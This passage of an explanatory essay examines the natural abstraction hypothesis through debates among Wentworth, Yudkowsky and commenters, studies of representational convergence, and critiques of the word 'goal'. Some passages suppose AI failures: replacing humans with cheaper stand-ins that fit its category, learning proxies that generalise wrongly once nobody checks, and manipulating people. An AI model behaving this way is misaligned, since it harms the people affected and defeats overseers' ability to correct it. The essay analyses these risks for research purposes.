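The critic then asked whether modeling the world without natural abstractions is impossible or just not useful. The defender replied that it is possible but far less efficient. A system could simulate everything at the quantum level, but it would need exponentially more computation, or perhaps enormous amounts of data. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, but its predictions would be wrong. To reason both efficiently and correctly, it has to use natural abstractions. The critic said this cleared things up and that he had been trying to make a similar point with his two programs. A system can list 72 cases for a board of 36 pixels, but the equivalent list for a forest would be too long to be practical.

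Wentworth makes a similar argument about goals in a conversation that Soto (2024) published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept only because we care about large-scale patterns, and wouldn't be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that if this person wanted to predict the particle's position from earlier measurements of the same gas, they would want the same summary as everyone else. To a very good approximation, pressure, temperature and volume summarize everything in the earlier state that is relevant to the later one. This reply depends on the time gap, because over a very short interval the particle's earlier position would help a great deal.

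Another commenter put the two pixel players on the same board. A now has to predict where B will flip pixels, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle", although neither affects its own score. That seems to refute the claim that systems need similar utility functions to share abstractions. A needs B's concepts only because B keeps changing the board, and doesn't value understanding B for its own sake, whereas the critic had said he would come to share the honeybee's concepts only if his utility function gave weight to understanding them.

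Other commenters thought the essay overlooked obvious examples. One of them, deepthoughtlife, listed the counting numbers, "underwater", "empty" and "bigger", and argued that any intelligence that tried to abstract in the right domain would eventually discover such concepts. Another pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind, such as Helen Keller, can learn to use the same concepts as everybody else. These cases suggest that minds with different senses can acquire the same concepts, but the critic was disputing the stronger claim that they will do so by default, without setting out to learn one another's concepts.

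### Banning the name of the hypothesis

One commenter told the critic that the theory depends little on the convergence claim. On this view, the theory is based on what one can prove about the environments minds find themselves in.

The critic found this confusing. He had noticed, both in these comments and in conversation, that when he said many systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions, people replied that they obviously agreed. They then went on to another feature of the hypothesis without counting the failure as evidence against it. But he could cite several statements of the hypothesis, including Wentworth's and McDougall's, in which convergence is part of the claim. He therefore suggested that they taboo "the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis" and discuss what they thought was true about the world. He also asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, if existing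 cases of non-convergence were not.

The commenter answered that certain mathematical conditions lead systems to similar ontologies (the sets of concepts in which they represent the world), and that these conditions apply to AI systems. If different AI systems did not converge in how they represent reality, the commenter would consider the hypothesis disproven, or at least count this as evidence against it. The commenter would judge convergence with tools such as "natural latents", a later mathematical version of Wentworth's idea. The commenter added that the hypothesis holds under restricted assumptions, and that the open question is how restricted they are.

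The commenter began by playing down convergence, but when asked for possible evidence, offered convergence among AI systems. That is some progress, because the two could now say, before looking at the same AI systems, which results would count against each side's view.

### Electrons and "easy to understand"

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, also tries to find the source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. He looks for a "delta", a small difference in belief whose consequences account for most of their other differences. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI has no "thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".

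Wentworth thinks that if nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into a powerful AI's ontology, the AI can't reliably follow our instructions, because it has no faithful version of what they mean. If it cares about keeping "humans" around, it cares about its own version of that category, and may replace us with something that fits the category and takes fewer resources. Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable if human concepts can't be translated. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about the concepts.

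Yudkowsky's answer in the comments depended on the kind of concept. He expected some match between an AI's concepts and human ones for concepts that only predict the natural world, and it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected a worse match for concepts to do with actions and what they make possible, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI might have no such thing as effort, and might instead sort problems by how they respond to seven kinds of method. But he thought "easy to understand" might be general enough for a mapping to exist.

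He regards both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective. So he can accept that AI systems will share our concept of an electron and still be pessimistic about the concepts that alignment needs. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine-learning methods can robustly point an AI in *any* direction its builders intend, even when the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect those methods to do this either.

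Wentworth replied to the part about reflective concepts a year and a half later. He thought it obvious that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as a human does, and had wondered why Yudkowsky considered this relevant. But he thought, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. Someone else had already made a similar argument about values. People behave enough like agents that anything predicting them efficiently will probably represent what they are trying to achieve. This gives us no particular reason to expect the AI to want the same things.

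Much of this part of the disagreement came from the word "use". An AI can use a concept to predict people, as system A would use "rim" to predict system B, without applying it to its own thinking. Yudkowsky was mostly describing how an AI would think about its own affairs, while Wentworth was also interested in what it would need to model ours.

### Better predictions in a different ontology

Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* rejects the hypothesis but expects powerful AI systems to understand humans just fine. The commenter argues that the human model of the world leads to some prediction error, and that a powerful AI will try to predict much more accurately, which it can only do with a very different ontology. The AI could still picture the human model accurately, and would see that the things we say we want make sense only inside that model. The commenter compares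 this to a four-year-old's theory that the government does bad things because it contains Evil people, and that the solution is to replace them with Good people. An adult can understand the theory perfectly well but wouldn't use it for anything serious.

The same commenter expects very powerful AI systems to end up modelling the world in ways similar to *one another*. In Wentworth's terms, this commenter accepts convergence among powerful AI systems but denies human-compatibility. The commenter in the other exchange would have treated non-convergence among AI systems as evidence against the hypothesis. If researchers find that AI systems do converge, that commenter will count it in favour of the hypothesis, but the first commenter, who rejects the hypothesis, will have expected it too.

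It therefore matters which systems somebody has compared. Wentworth's *Natural Latents* lists three kinds of evidence for convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already share most of their concepts with the adults around them. Neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that people recognize. Engineers have also successfully grafted and merged different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that, according to a few studies, representations in different AI models grow more similar as the models become more capable. That supports convergence among AI systems, but the commenter who rejects the hypothesis predicts that AI concepts will move away from human ones once prediction error gets low enough.

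The comparison between humans and AI is also the hardest to interpret. A commenter thought that interpretability work at Anthropic and OpenAI had more or less settled the question in Wentworth's favour, since most of the concepts that researchers extracted from language models looked familiar. But the commenter added that this isn't very surprising in models whose basic training is to predict text that people wrote. The OpenAI work's first author replied that people overrate how explainable these features are, because a simple description of a feature usually fails to predict when the feature will be active.

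### What could an AI without human concepts not do?

Wentworth described an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, to show what a capable AI without human concepts might look like. Its model includes people implicitly, since they are made of these fields, but it never reasons in terms of "person" or "company". He doesn't expect a strong AI to work like this, and said he was playing devil's advocate.

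A commenter, ozziegooen, assumed that the AI could build human concepts whenever it needed them, just as a physicist can do school mechanics without thinking about relativity. Wentworth asked why it would do so, since it could pass an exam by simulating how the grader would react to each possible answer and giving the one that scored best. Ozziegooen then asked why it should matter whether the AI "understands" our ontology if it can always act as though it does. If the distinction matters a lot, there should be concrete things the AI can't do.

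Wentworth answered that the AI would perform well only by its own version of the goal. If somebody told it to optimize a company in a way that they would accept after much deliberation, its version of "company" or "accept" might differ greatly from theirs in unfamiliar situations. Ozziegooen replied that the AI could accurately work out whether a human would count something as part of the company.

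Another commenter thought that this would work only while there was an actual human to predict. Suppose a philosopher corrects the AI during training. The AI may learn to predict what he thinks, but it may instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of his room, or the state of a computer memory that holds his works. All of these would fit the training data equally well. These predictions would differ once the philosopher left the room or someone reused the memory, but by then nobody would be correcting the AI. This meets ozziegooen's challenge, because the AI would be unable to extend human judgements correctly to cases that no human judges.

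Someone with a background in machine learning objected that developers check for such failures by testing a model on data held back from training. A company whose model got worse after release would also have a strong financial reason to fix it. The other commenter replied that held-back data usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same accidental correlations, and that nobody can set up an experiment from which the experimenters are absent. The second point seems too strong, because researchers can break a particular accidental correlation, for instance by moving the philosopher's works to another computer and checking whether the AI's answers change. They can't break every one, though, so an AI that passed many such tests could still fail in some way nobody had thought of.

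Another commenter argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our physics books or manipulate us effectively. It would have to redo science by slow experiment, and we would have plenty of time to unplug it. This argument doesn't apply to the quantum-field AI, which could simulate its readers and listeners. But it is a reasonable argument against expecting danger from an AI that can't share our concepts and lacks the computing power for such simulations.

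Another commenter said the hypothesis isn't clear enough to turn out true or false, and preferred to talk directly about the probability that AI systems will generalize catastrophically. This keeps the worry but leaves out Wentworth's explanation for it. An AI with thoroughly human concepts might still generalize catastrophically, so we couldn't tell from a high probability of catastrophe whether its concepts were alien.

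### The claims without the name

The table restates the claims from both exchanges without "natural abstraction".

| Claim | Who affirms it | Who denies it | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For most physical systems, a small summary holds what is relevant far away. | Wentworth | Nobody quoted here; the critic in *Abstractions are not Natural* offers a version of it as a fallback | Whether small summaries predict distant events about as well as full descriptions do |
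| Generally capable systems in the same environment come to use the same summaries, even if their goals and training pressures differ. | The critic's first respondent | The critic | Training capable systems with different goals in one environment and comparing their concepts |
| These summaries form a discrete set. | The same respondent | Nobody outright | Whether the boundaries of concepts cluster or vary continuously |
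| Powerful AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways. | Wentworth; the commenter who expects lower prediction error | The critic, unless the systems are alike | Comparing AI systems with one another |
| Sufficiently accurate prediction requires concepts very different from human ones. | The same commenter | Wentworth, who gives some weight to the opposite view | Whether AI concepts move away from human ones as prediction error falls |
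| An AI will think about its own affairs with "easy to understand", as humans do. | Nobody quoted here | Wentworth; Yudkowsky, with a hedge | Finding the concept at work in the AI's own planning |
| An AI that predicts people will represent their reflective concepts. | Wentworth, tentatively | Yudkowsky doubts that it must | Looking for these concepts in the AI's model of people |
| An AI will extend human judgements correctly to cases that nobody judges. | Ozziegooen, for a sufficiently capable AI | The commenter with the philosopher example | Breaking accidental correlations after training |

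The disagreement about whether an AI would use "easy to understand" in its own thinking disappeared, because Wentworth had never expected an AI to use the concept that way. The claims of McDougall and the critic, which seem contradictory, are also compatible. McDougall's definition is that there is some abstraction *a* that a wide variety of systems use. The critic, in what he calls a combative mood, offers to take any abstraction *a* that someone names and build a system without it. Even if he built one peculiar system for each abstraction, plenty of other systems could still use it. They still disagree about how wide the variety is, and about whether the world or the similarity of the systems explains why they share abstractions.

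The disagreements about accurate prediction and unsupervised cases also remain. They matter most for alignment because they concern AI systems more capable than the people who would have to check them. Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree more about concepts than Wentworth first guessed, but they still differ over how much of human values an AI would represent in a usable form.

The dispute between the critic and his first respondent is harder to test than it looks in the table. The respondent exempts systems that aren't capable enough, but doesn't say how capable they have to be. A defender could therefore dismiss any system that fails to converge as too narrow to count, unless both sides agree beforehand on a measure of capability that doesn't depend on which concepts a system has.

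## Which measurements could count against the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Without a way to tell whether two systems have learned the same abstraction, the critic and the defenders in *Abstractions are not Natural* could train both systems in one environment and still disagree about the result. Researchers have proposed mathematical conditions that a natural abstraction should meet and have used scores that compare the internals of neural networks. These replacements for the word "abstraction" test different claims, so a result can count against one version of the hypothesis without bearing on another.

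### Convergence and redundancy

*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) reviews Wentworth's work and distinguishes two claims that people sometimes confuse. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that many parts of a system carry. One of the paper's examples is a turning gear. Its rotation speed is redundant because anyone can estimate it from any small patch, given the patch's distance from the axle, whereas nothing on the far side of the gear reveals the velocity of a single atom.

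Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might settle on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or they might use redundant information in very different ways. For example, a gear's speed *ω* and its temperature *T* are both redundant, and so is any mixture *aω* + *bT*. One mind could track *ω* and *T* while another tracked only 2*ω* + 3*T*. To rule out the mixtures, Wentworth also needs to claim that the abstractions most minds use form a roughly discrete set. Jenner and colleagues list this as one of nine subclaims, and they found no theorem that supported it.

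They also found no theorem showing that evolution or training leads minds to use redundant information, so universality was unproved in every form. Nobody had proved that the summaries are small either, although Wentworth had once called that claim "basically proven". He was relying on his telephone theorem, which is about information passed along a chain. Information about the starting point can shrink at each step but can't grow or fall below zero, so it must level off, and whatever survives in the long run is passed on perfectly.

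The theorem doesn't limit how much survives, and it describes only what happens at infinite distance. People mostly use concepts at moderate distances. The speed of a gear matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise would erase any information about that speed long before it reached another galaxy.

Jenner and colleagues thought that intuition and examples were substantial evidence for many of the hypothesis's subclaims, but they worried that readers would think this evidence came from the theorems. They were also concerned that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

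### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell gave a more precise replacement for "natural abstraction". A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A latent Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

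- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose a machine prints two pages, X₁ and X₂. It tosses one coin to choose red or blue ink (Λ) for both pages, then a new coin for each page to choose a star or a circle. The pages are correlated, because both are red half the time, whereas independent pages would both be red only a quarter of the time. If you know the ink is red, the chance of a star on page one and a circle on page two is 1/4, the product of their separate chances (1/2 × 1/2). The same holds for every other combination of shapes and for blue ink, so colour satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because either page alone is enough to tell you the colour.

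Other latents meet only one condition. "The colour and the shape on page one" satisfies mediation, but you can't read the shape on page one from page two. "Both pages are paper" is obvious from either page, but it doesn't explain why their colours match. Colour is the smallest latent that explains the link between the pages, and the largest you can read from each page alone.

Wentworth and Lorell use this to show when two agents can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. The paper proves that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

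In the printing example, colour appears on both pages, and Bob's latent has to explain everything that links them, so it must determine the colour. This is the "if" half. For the "only if" half, Bob could use all of page one or all of page two as his latent, since either satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each page alone, which is the redundancy condition. Bob's latent may also contain details that Alice can't recover from hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

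Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the paper also proves approximate versions. In its worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The approximate versions partly answer the complaint about infinite distances, since they apply to finite systems.

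### What would a failed translation show?

No experiment can refute a theorem. If two AI systems had concepts that nobody could translate, a defender of the hypothesis could say that the systems don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They might make different predictions, or one of them might have a latent that leaves some link between the parts unexplained.

The first possibility matters for the commenter who expected very accurate AI systems to need concepts unlike ours. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so the theorem can't show that this commenter is wrong. A defender can reply that Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so people and a superhuman predictor could still share concepts wherever people already predict well. This seems right for the temperature of a gas, but it is harder to say what X₁ and X₂ would be for a concept such as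 fairness.

The agents also have to agree on how to divide the system into parts. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. If we describe the system by the two positions, it contains redundant information, because we can infer from either position which side both particles are on. Physicists also describe such systems by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy disappears.

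A defender can reply that physical influences are local, so the parts should be regions of space. That is reasonable, but the regions also have to be the right size. You can't tell from a single atom whether it came from a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't a natural latent over atoms. It might be one over chunks large enough to contain fur or DNA. To test whether "dog" meets the conditions, both sides would have to choose the chunk size before looking at the result.

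The clearest evidence against the redundant information hypothesis would be a concept that people and AI systems both rely on but that fails the two conditions. It wouldn't count against universality, since the systems would still share the concept. Evidence against universality would have to show that capable systems ignore natural latents in their environment. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that systems will tend to use natural latents, for example because a system with limited bandwidth needs a small summary. They say this question wasn't their main focus.

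Data can also determine a concept without anyone being able to read the concept from it. Before the 2025 paper appeared, Jenner and colleagues had objected that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Some functions scramble data in ways that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version still determines the original, so it contains all the same information. If researchers failed to find a human concept in an AI, a defender of the hypothesis could say that it was there in scrambled form. This would be consistent with the theorem, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to find the concept and get the AI to pursue it.

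### Counting shared neighbours

Most experiments so far have compared the insides of neural networks without using natural latents. A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the coordinates of a point. One network's coordinates mean nothing in another, so researchers often compare which inputs each network places close together.

**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** is a common way to do this. The score is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items.

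Suppose a vision model embeds five photographs and a language model embeds their captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model places its items on a line, and *k* is 2.

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Neighbours in vision model | Neighbours in language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 5 | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1/2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
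| Cat | 3 | 6 | wolf, dog | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Car | 10 | 9 | bus, cat | bus, cat | 1 |
| Bus | 12 | 11 | car, cat | car, cat | 1 |

The average is 0.8, but two models with randomly chosen neighbours would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, the chance score is about 0.01.

The score also doesn't reflect most facts about distance. If the wolf were at −100 instead of 0 in the language model, every list of neighbours would stay the same, and so would the score.

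Two systems can share a concept and still get a low score. Suppose two models represent the four kinds of printed page: red star, red circle, blue star and blue circle. Model A puts pages of different colours 100 units apart and pages of different shapes 1 unit apart, while model B does the reverse. The nearest neighbour of the red star is the red circle in A and the blue star in B. With *k* = 1 the overlap is zero for all four pages, but we could easily read the colour from either model.

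Neighbour overlap tests whether two systems treat the same differences as important. This is a stronger claim than saying that one system's latent determines the other's. As evidence that neural networks largely converge, Wentworth and Lorell cite a well-known study that uses this measure. The study gives their theory some indirect support, but it doesn't test for natural latents.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

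*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks had more nearest neighbours in common, meaning the images each model represented as most similar to a given image. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the rest was noise or "major differences left to explain".

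"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains convergence by arguing that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. It doesn't predict convergence among special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts. This resembles the reply that the players of the pixel game were too narrow to count. The paper also concedes that models can't fully converge if their data contain different information. For example, it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

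Part of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two effects that raise the scores of larger networks. First, on measures that compare the whole arrangement of points, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), even unrelated embeddings get a positive score that grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *n* the number of items. Second, deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the best match will score high partly by chance.

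To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that, for instance, the photograph of the dog went with the caption about the bus. They then counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. CKA and similar measures mostly stopped rising with model size. Neighbour overlap still showed significant agreement between vision and language models, although the distances to those neighbours didn't converge. EPFL, the team's university, reports the same pattern for video and language. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which.

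Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the shared neighbours are really local. In a set of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may not be much like it, because nothing more similar is available. Koepke and colleagues kept the same test items but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.135 in the small set to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger pools, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the drop.

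When Koepke and colleagues instead let *k* grow to 1% of the pool, agreement between the vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. For example, a vision model may match a picture of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model may match the picture's caption to one about the same make of car.

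They also tested whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. With a pool of a million and *k* = 10, the trend disappeared. In the original small set, it partly continued for newer models when they measured skill by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion, but levelled off when they used reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words to test whether short captions lower the agreement between vision and language models by leaving out too much of the picture. Longer captions helped, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision models on a measure of the full ordering of distances, but 83–92% on CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure.

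These results count against the claim that networks of all kinds are approaching an identical representation. They are much less damaging to Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about high-level concepts. He would predict roughly these shared categories, but he never claimed that minds would agree about which car most resembles another. If the agreement had also collapsed with *k* at 1% of the pool, the models would hardly have shared categories either, and the results would have been harder to reconcile with his hypothesis. Fine structure could still matter for alignment, since an AI might share our broad category of "person" but draw its boundaries differently.

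These papers seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) place the criteria for "aligned" in a single mathematical ordering, and argue that researchers reached different conclusions because they tested different criteria. They also report that the training procedure and objective decide which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. This finding challenges the defender who said that differences in selection pressure shouldn't prevent convergence. The defender could reply that the study's thousands of training runs used theoretical models, which may be too simple to count as generally capable.

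The choice of test items also affects the score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a set of embeddings depends on the input data as well as the model, so the model alone is unlikely to explain a high score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to both horses and cows on dark nights, it could mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Two models could therefore agree on every daylight photograph in a test but differ on cows in the dark.

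### Translating between models and matching their features

Another test, **model stitching**, measures whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple connecting layer, and feed it into the later layers of a second network. They train only the connecting layer. If the combined network works well, the first network's representation must contain the information the second one needs.

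This is closer to the question about Alice and Bob, because a connecting layer can stretch or shrink distances. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to answer questions about pictures and write captions. In other work, an encoder trained on English text worked with a decoder trained on French.

A failure would count against the claim that the two networks represent the same information in an easily translatable form. Defenders could always ask for a more flexible connecting layer, but a very flexible layer might learn the missing concept by itself. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how simple the layer has to be.

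Translation is harder without paired examples, such as a photograph and its caption. One approach is to learn a map from the first model's embeddings to the second's and another map back, and require that a round trip end near where it began. Success would suggest that the two spaces have similar shapes, since nobody has told the system which points correspond. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2025 method of this kind among the results that people often read as evidence of convergence, but object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real-world data with several modalities. Failure would be weak evidence against shared concepts, because two models can contain the same information in spaces of quite different shapes, as the printed pages show.

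Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to compare models one concept at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) compares models using these features and states the underlying assumption that sparse factors generate what the models observe.

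If a feature consistently appeared in one capable model but had no counterpart in another, that would count against convergence on that concept. A defender of the hypothesis could respond that the autoencoder may have missed the feature or split it into several. To check this, researchers could train several autoencoders on the same model and see how much the features they find differ.

Older evidence about individual features is mixed. Huh and colleagues cite "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Jenner and colleagues cite a study of small networks trained on a mathematical task, which learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. Someone who claims convergence only for generally capable systems could dismiss these networks as too narrow, but the result is harder to reconcile with the claim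 that *most* cognitive systems converge.

### Did the models learn their concepts from us?

Language models learn from text that people wrote. If a model has a concept of "tree" much like ours, the world may have led both people and the model to that concept, or the model may have picked it up from us. The natural abstraction hypothesis and simple imitation both predict that the concepts will match, so we can't use a match to decide between them. Comparisons between language models have the same problem, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

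Images don't remove the problem, because people took most of the photographs, chose what to photograph, and wrote the captions that researchers use to pair pictures with text. Koepke and colleagues say the agreement about broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues note that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could also produce human-like representations.

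Similar architectures can also raise the scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that randomly initialized models were more similar (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper concludes that training makes representations less similar, and attributes much of the similarity between language models to their common architecture and the statistics of language. Since width can inflate CKA, the size of the gap may not mean much. But an untrained network has learned no concepts, so a high score can't by itself show that two networks have learned the same ones.

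Models that learned from the same people should resemble each other even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, so their agreement supports it only weakly. Disagreement between them is more informative because it appears despite their common source.

Systems that didn't learn from human text would be a better test. Jenner and colleagues mention that researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. It can't have copied these concepts from human games, although people invented chess and the researchers were looking for concepts they already knew. Jenner and colleagues also cite the finding that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to stimuli at particular orientations.

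But orientation is a much simpler feature than "tree", let alone human values. *Convergence Without Understanding* makes a similar comparison with mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike but whose systems for planning and movement vary greatly between species. Even strong evidence of convergence in vision would leave much of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky unresolved, because Yudkowsky expected the worst match for reflective concepts.

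*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies neighbour overlap to world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. Researchers could train such models on recordings from automatic cameras and robots, without captions or human labels. If several became very good at predicting forests and none had anything like our concept of a tree, that would be strong evidence against the claim that capable systems converge on human concepts. Defenders could still say that the models weren't general enough. If the models did have the concept, they couldn't have learned it by reading about trees.

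## What can replace the word "goal"?

Even if an AI shares our concepts, people expect how it uses them to depend on its goals. AI researchers had doubts about the word "goal" long before language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND".

McDermott thought it useful in ordinary programming to name a routine after its purpose, because the programmer already knows how to do the job. But a researcher who calls a program UNDERSTAND doesn't yet know how to make a machine understand anything, and by using that name he assumes he has succeeded. McDermott advised him to call the program G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. He could also name it after how it works. If he thought that understanding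 consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, he could call it NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and people could argue about that theory.

G0034 breaks Yudkowsky's ban on newly coined words, but harmlessly, since nobody would mistake it for an explanation.

### Suggestive names in alignment

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Alex Turner (2024) applied McDermott's warning to his own field, alignment research. His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "inner goal". He also objects to "reward". In reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, the reward is a number used to adjust the system. But the word also suggests something that the system likes or will seek, which is a separate claim. Turner thought that much of the case for AI accidents came down to "subtle word games", and that he had probably lost about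 3,000 hours to them.

One commenter agreed that the terms mislead people, but not that the case depends on them. The commenter and Turner tested this on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about what a trained AI might come to pursue. The commenter replaced "reward" with, roughly, whatever led to reinforcement during training, and thought the argument "would stand totally fine". Turner thought that without the word there was less reason to single out particular long-term goals. With the word banned, they still disagreed about what this kind of training makes a system do later.

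Another commenter, who would add "goal" and "deception" to Turner's list, thought such terms much less often confuse senior safety researchers and people who have worked with real models. In this commenter's experience, the confused conversations mostly involved newcomers, who had often learned the arguments from people almost as new. The commenter expected Turner to disagree. Even if this one person's impression is right, senior researchers may each have a clear but different idea of what "goal" means.

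### Four replacements and a chess program

Researchers have used at least four descriptions in place of "this system has a goal":

- A utility function predicts what the system does.
- The system steers towards some outcome despite obstacles.
- Something inside the system represents an outcome and drives its actions.
- The system makes full use of its abilities on a task that somebody has set.

Suppose a strong chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. It counts the pieces on each side and gives checkmate the highest score. It then plays the move that leads to the best score its opponent can't prevent.

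All four descriptions fit this program. We can predict its moves much better if we assume that it prefers winning. It usually reaches checkmate whatever its opponent tries. Its scoring rule drives its choices. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would pick losing moves. It also plays games as well as its results on chess puzzles would lead us to expect.

The descriptions give different verdicts on some variants of the program.

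| Program | Does a preference for winning predict its moves? | Does it steer towards checkmate? | Does an inner representation of the outcome drive it? | Does it make full use of its abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A list of the same moves for every position | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A weak program that looks one move ahead | Slightly | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
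| The strong program with a fault that cuts its search short in games but not in puzzles | Less well | Less reliably | Yes | No |

Nobody could write out such a list for chess, though it is easy for the pixel game. The list plays exactly like the strong program, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching games. But the list has no scoring rule to reverse, so a programmer would have to rewrite its entries one by one to make it play for a loss. The weak program has a scoring rule and picks the best move it can find, but it still wins few games.

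Two people can also agree that the strong program has a goal but disagree about what it is. Taking a pawn might lose the game ten moves later, further ahead than the program can search. Someone who assumes that its goal is to win will wrongly expect it to leave the pawn alone, while someone who has read the scoring rule will correctly expect it to take the pawn.

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

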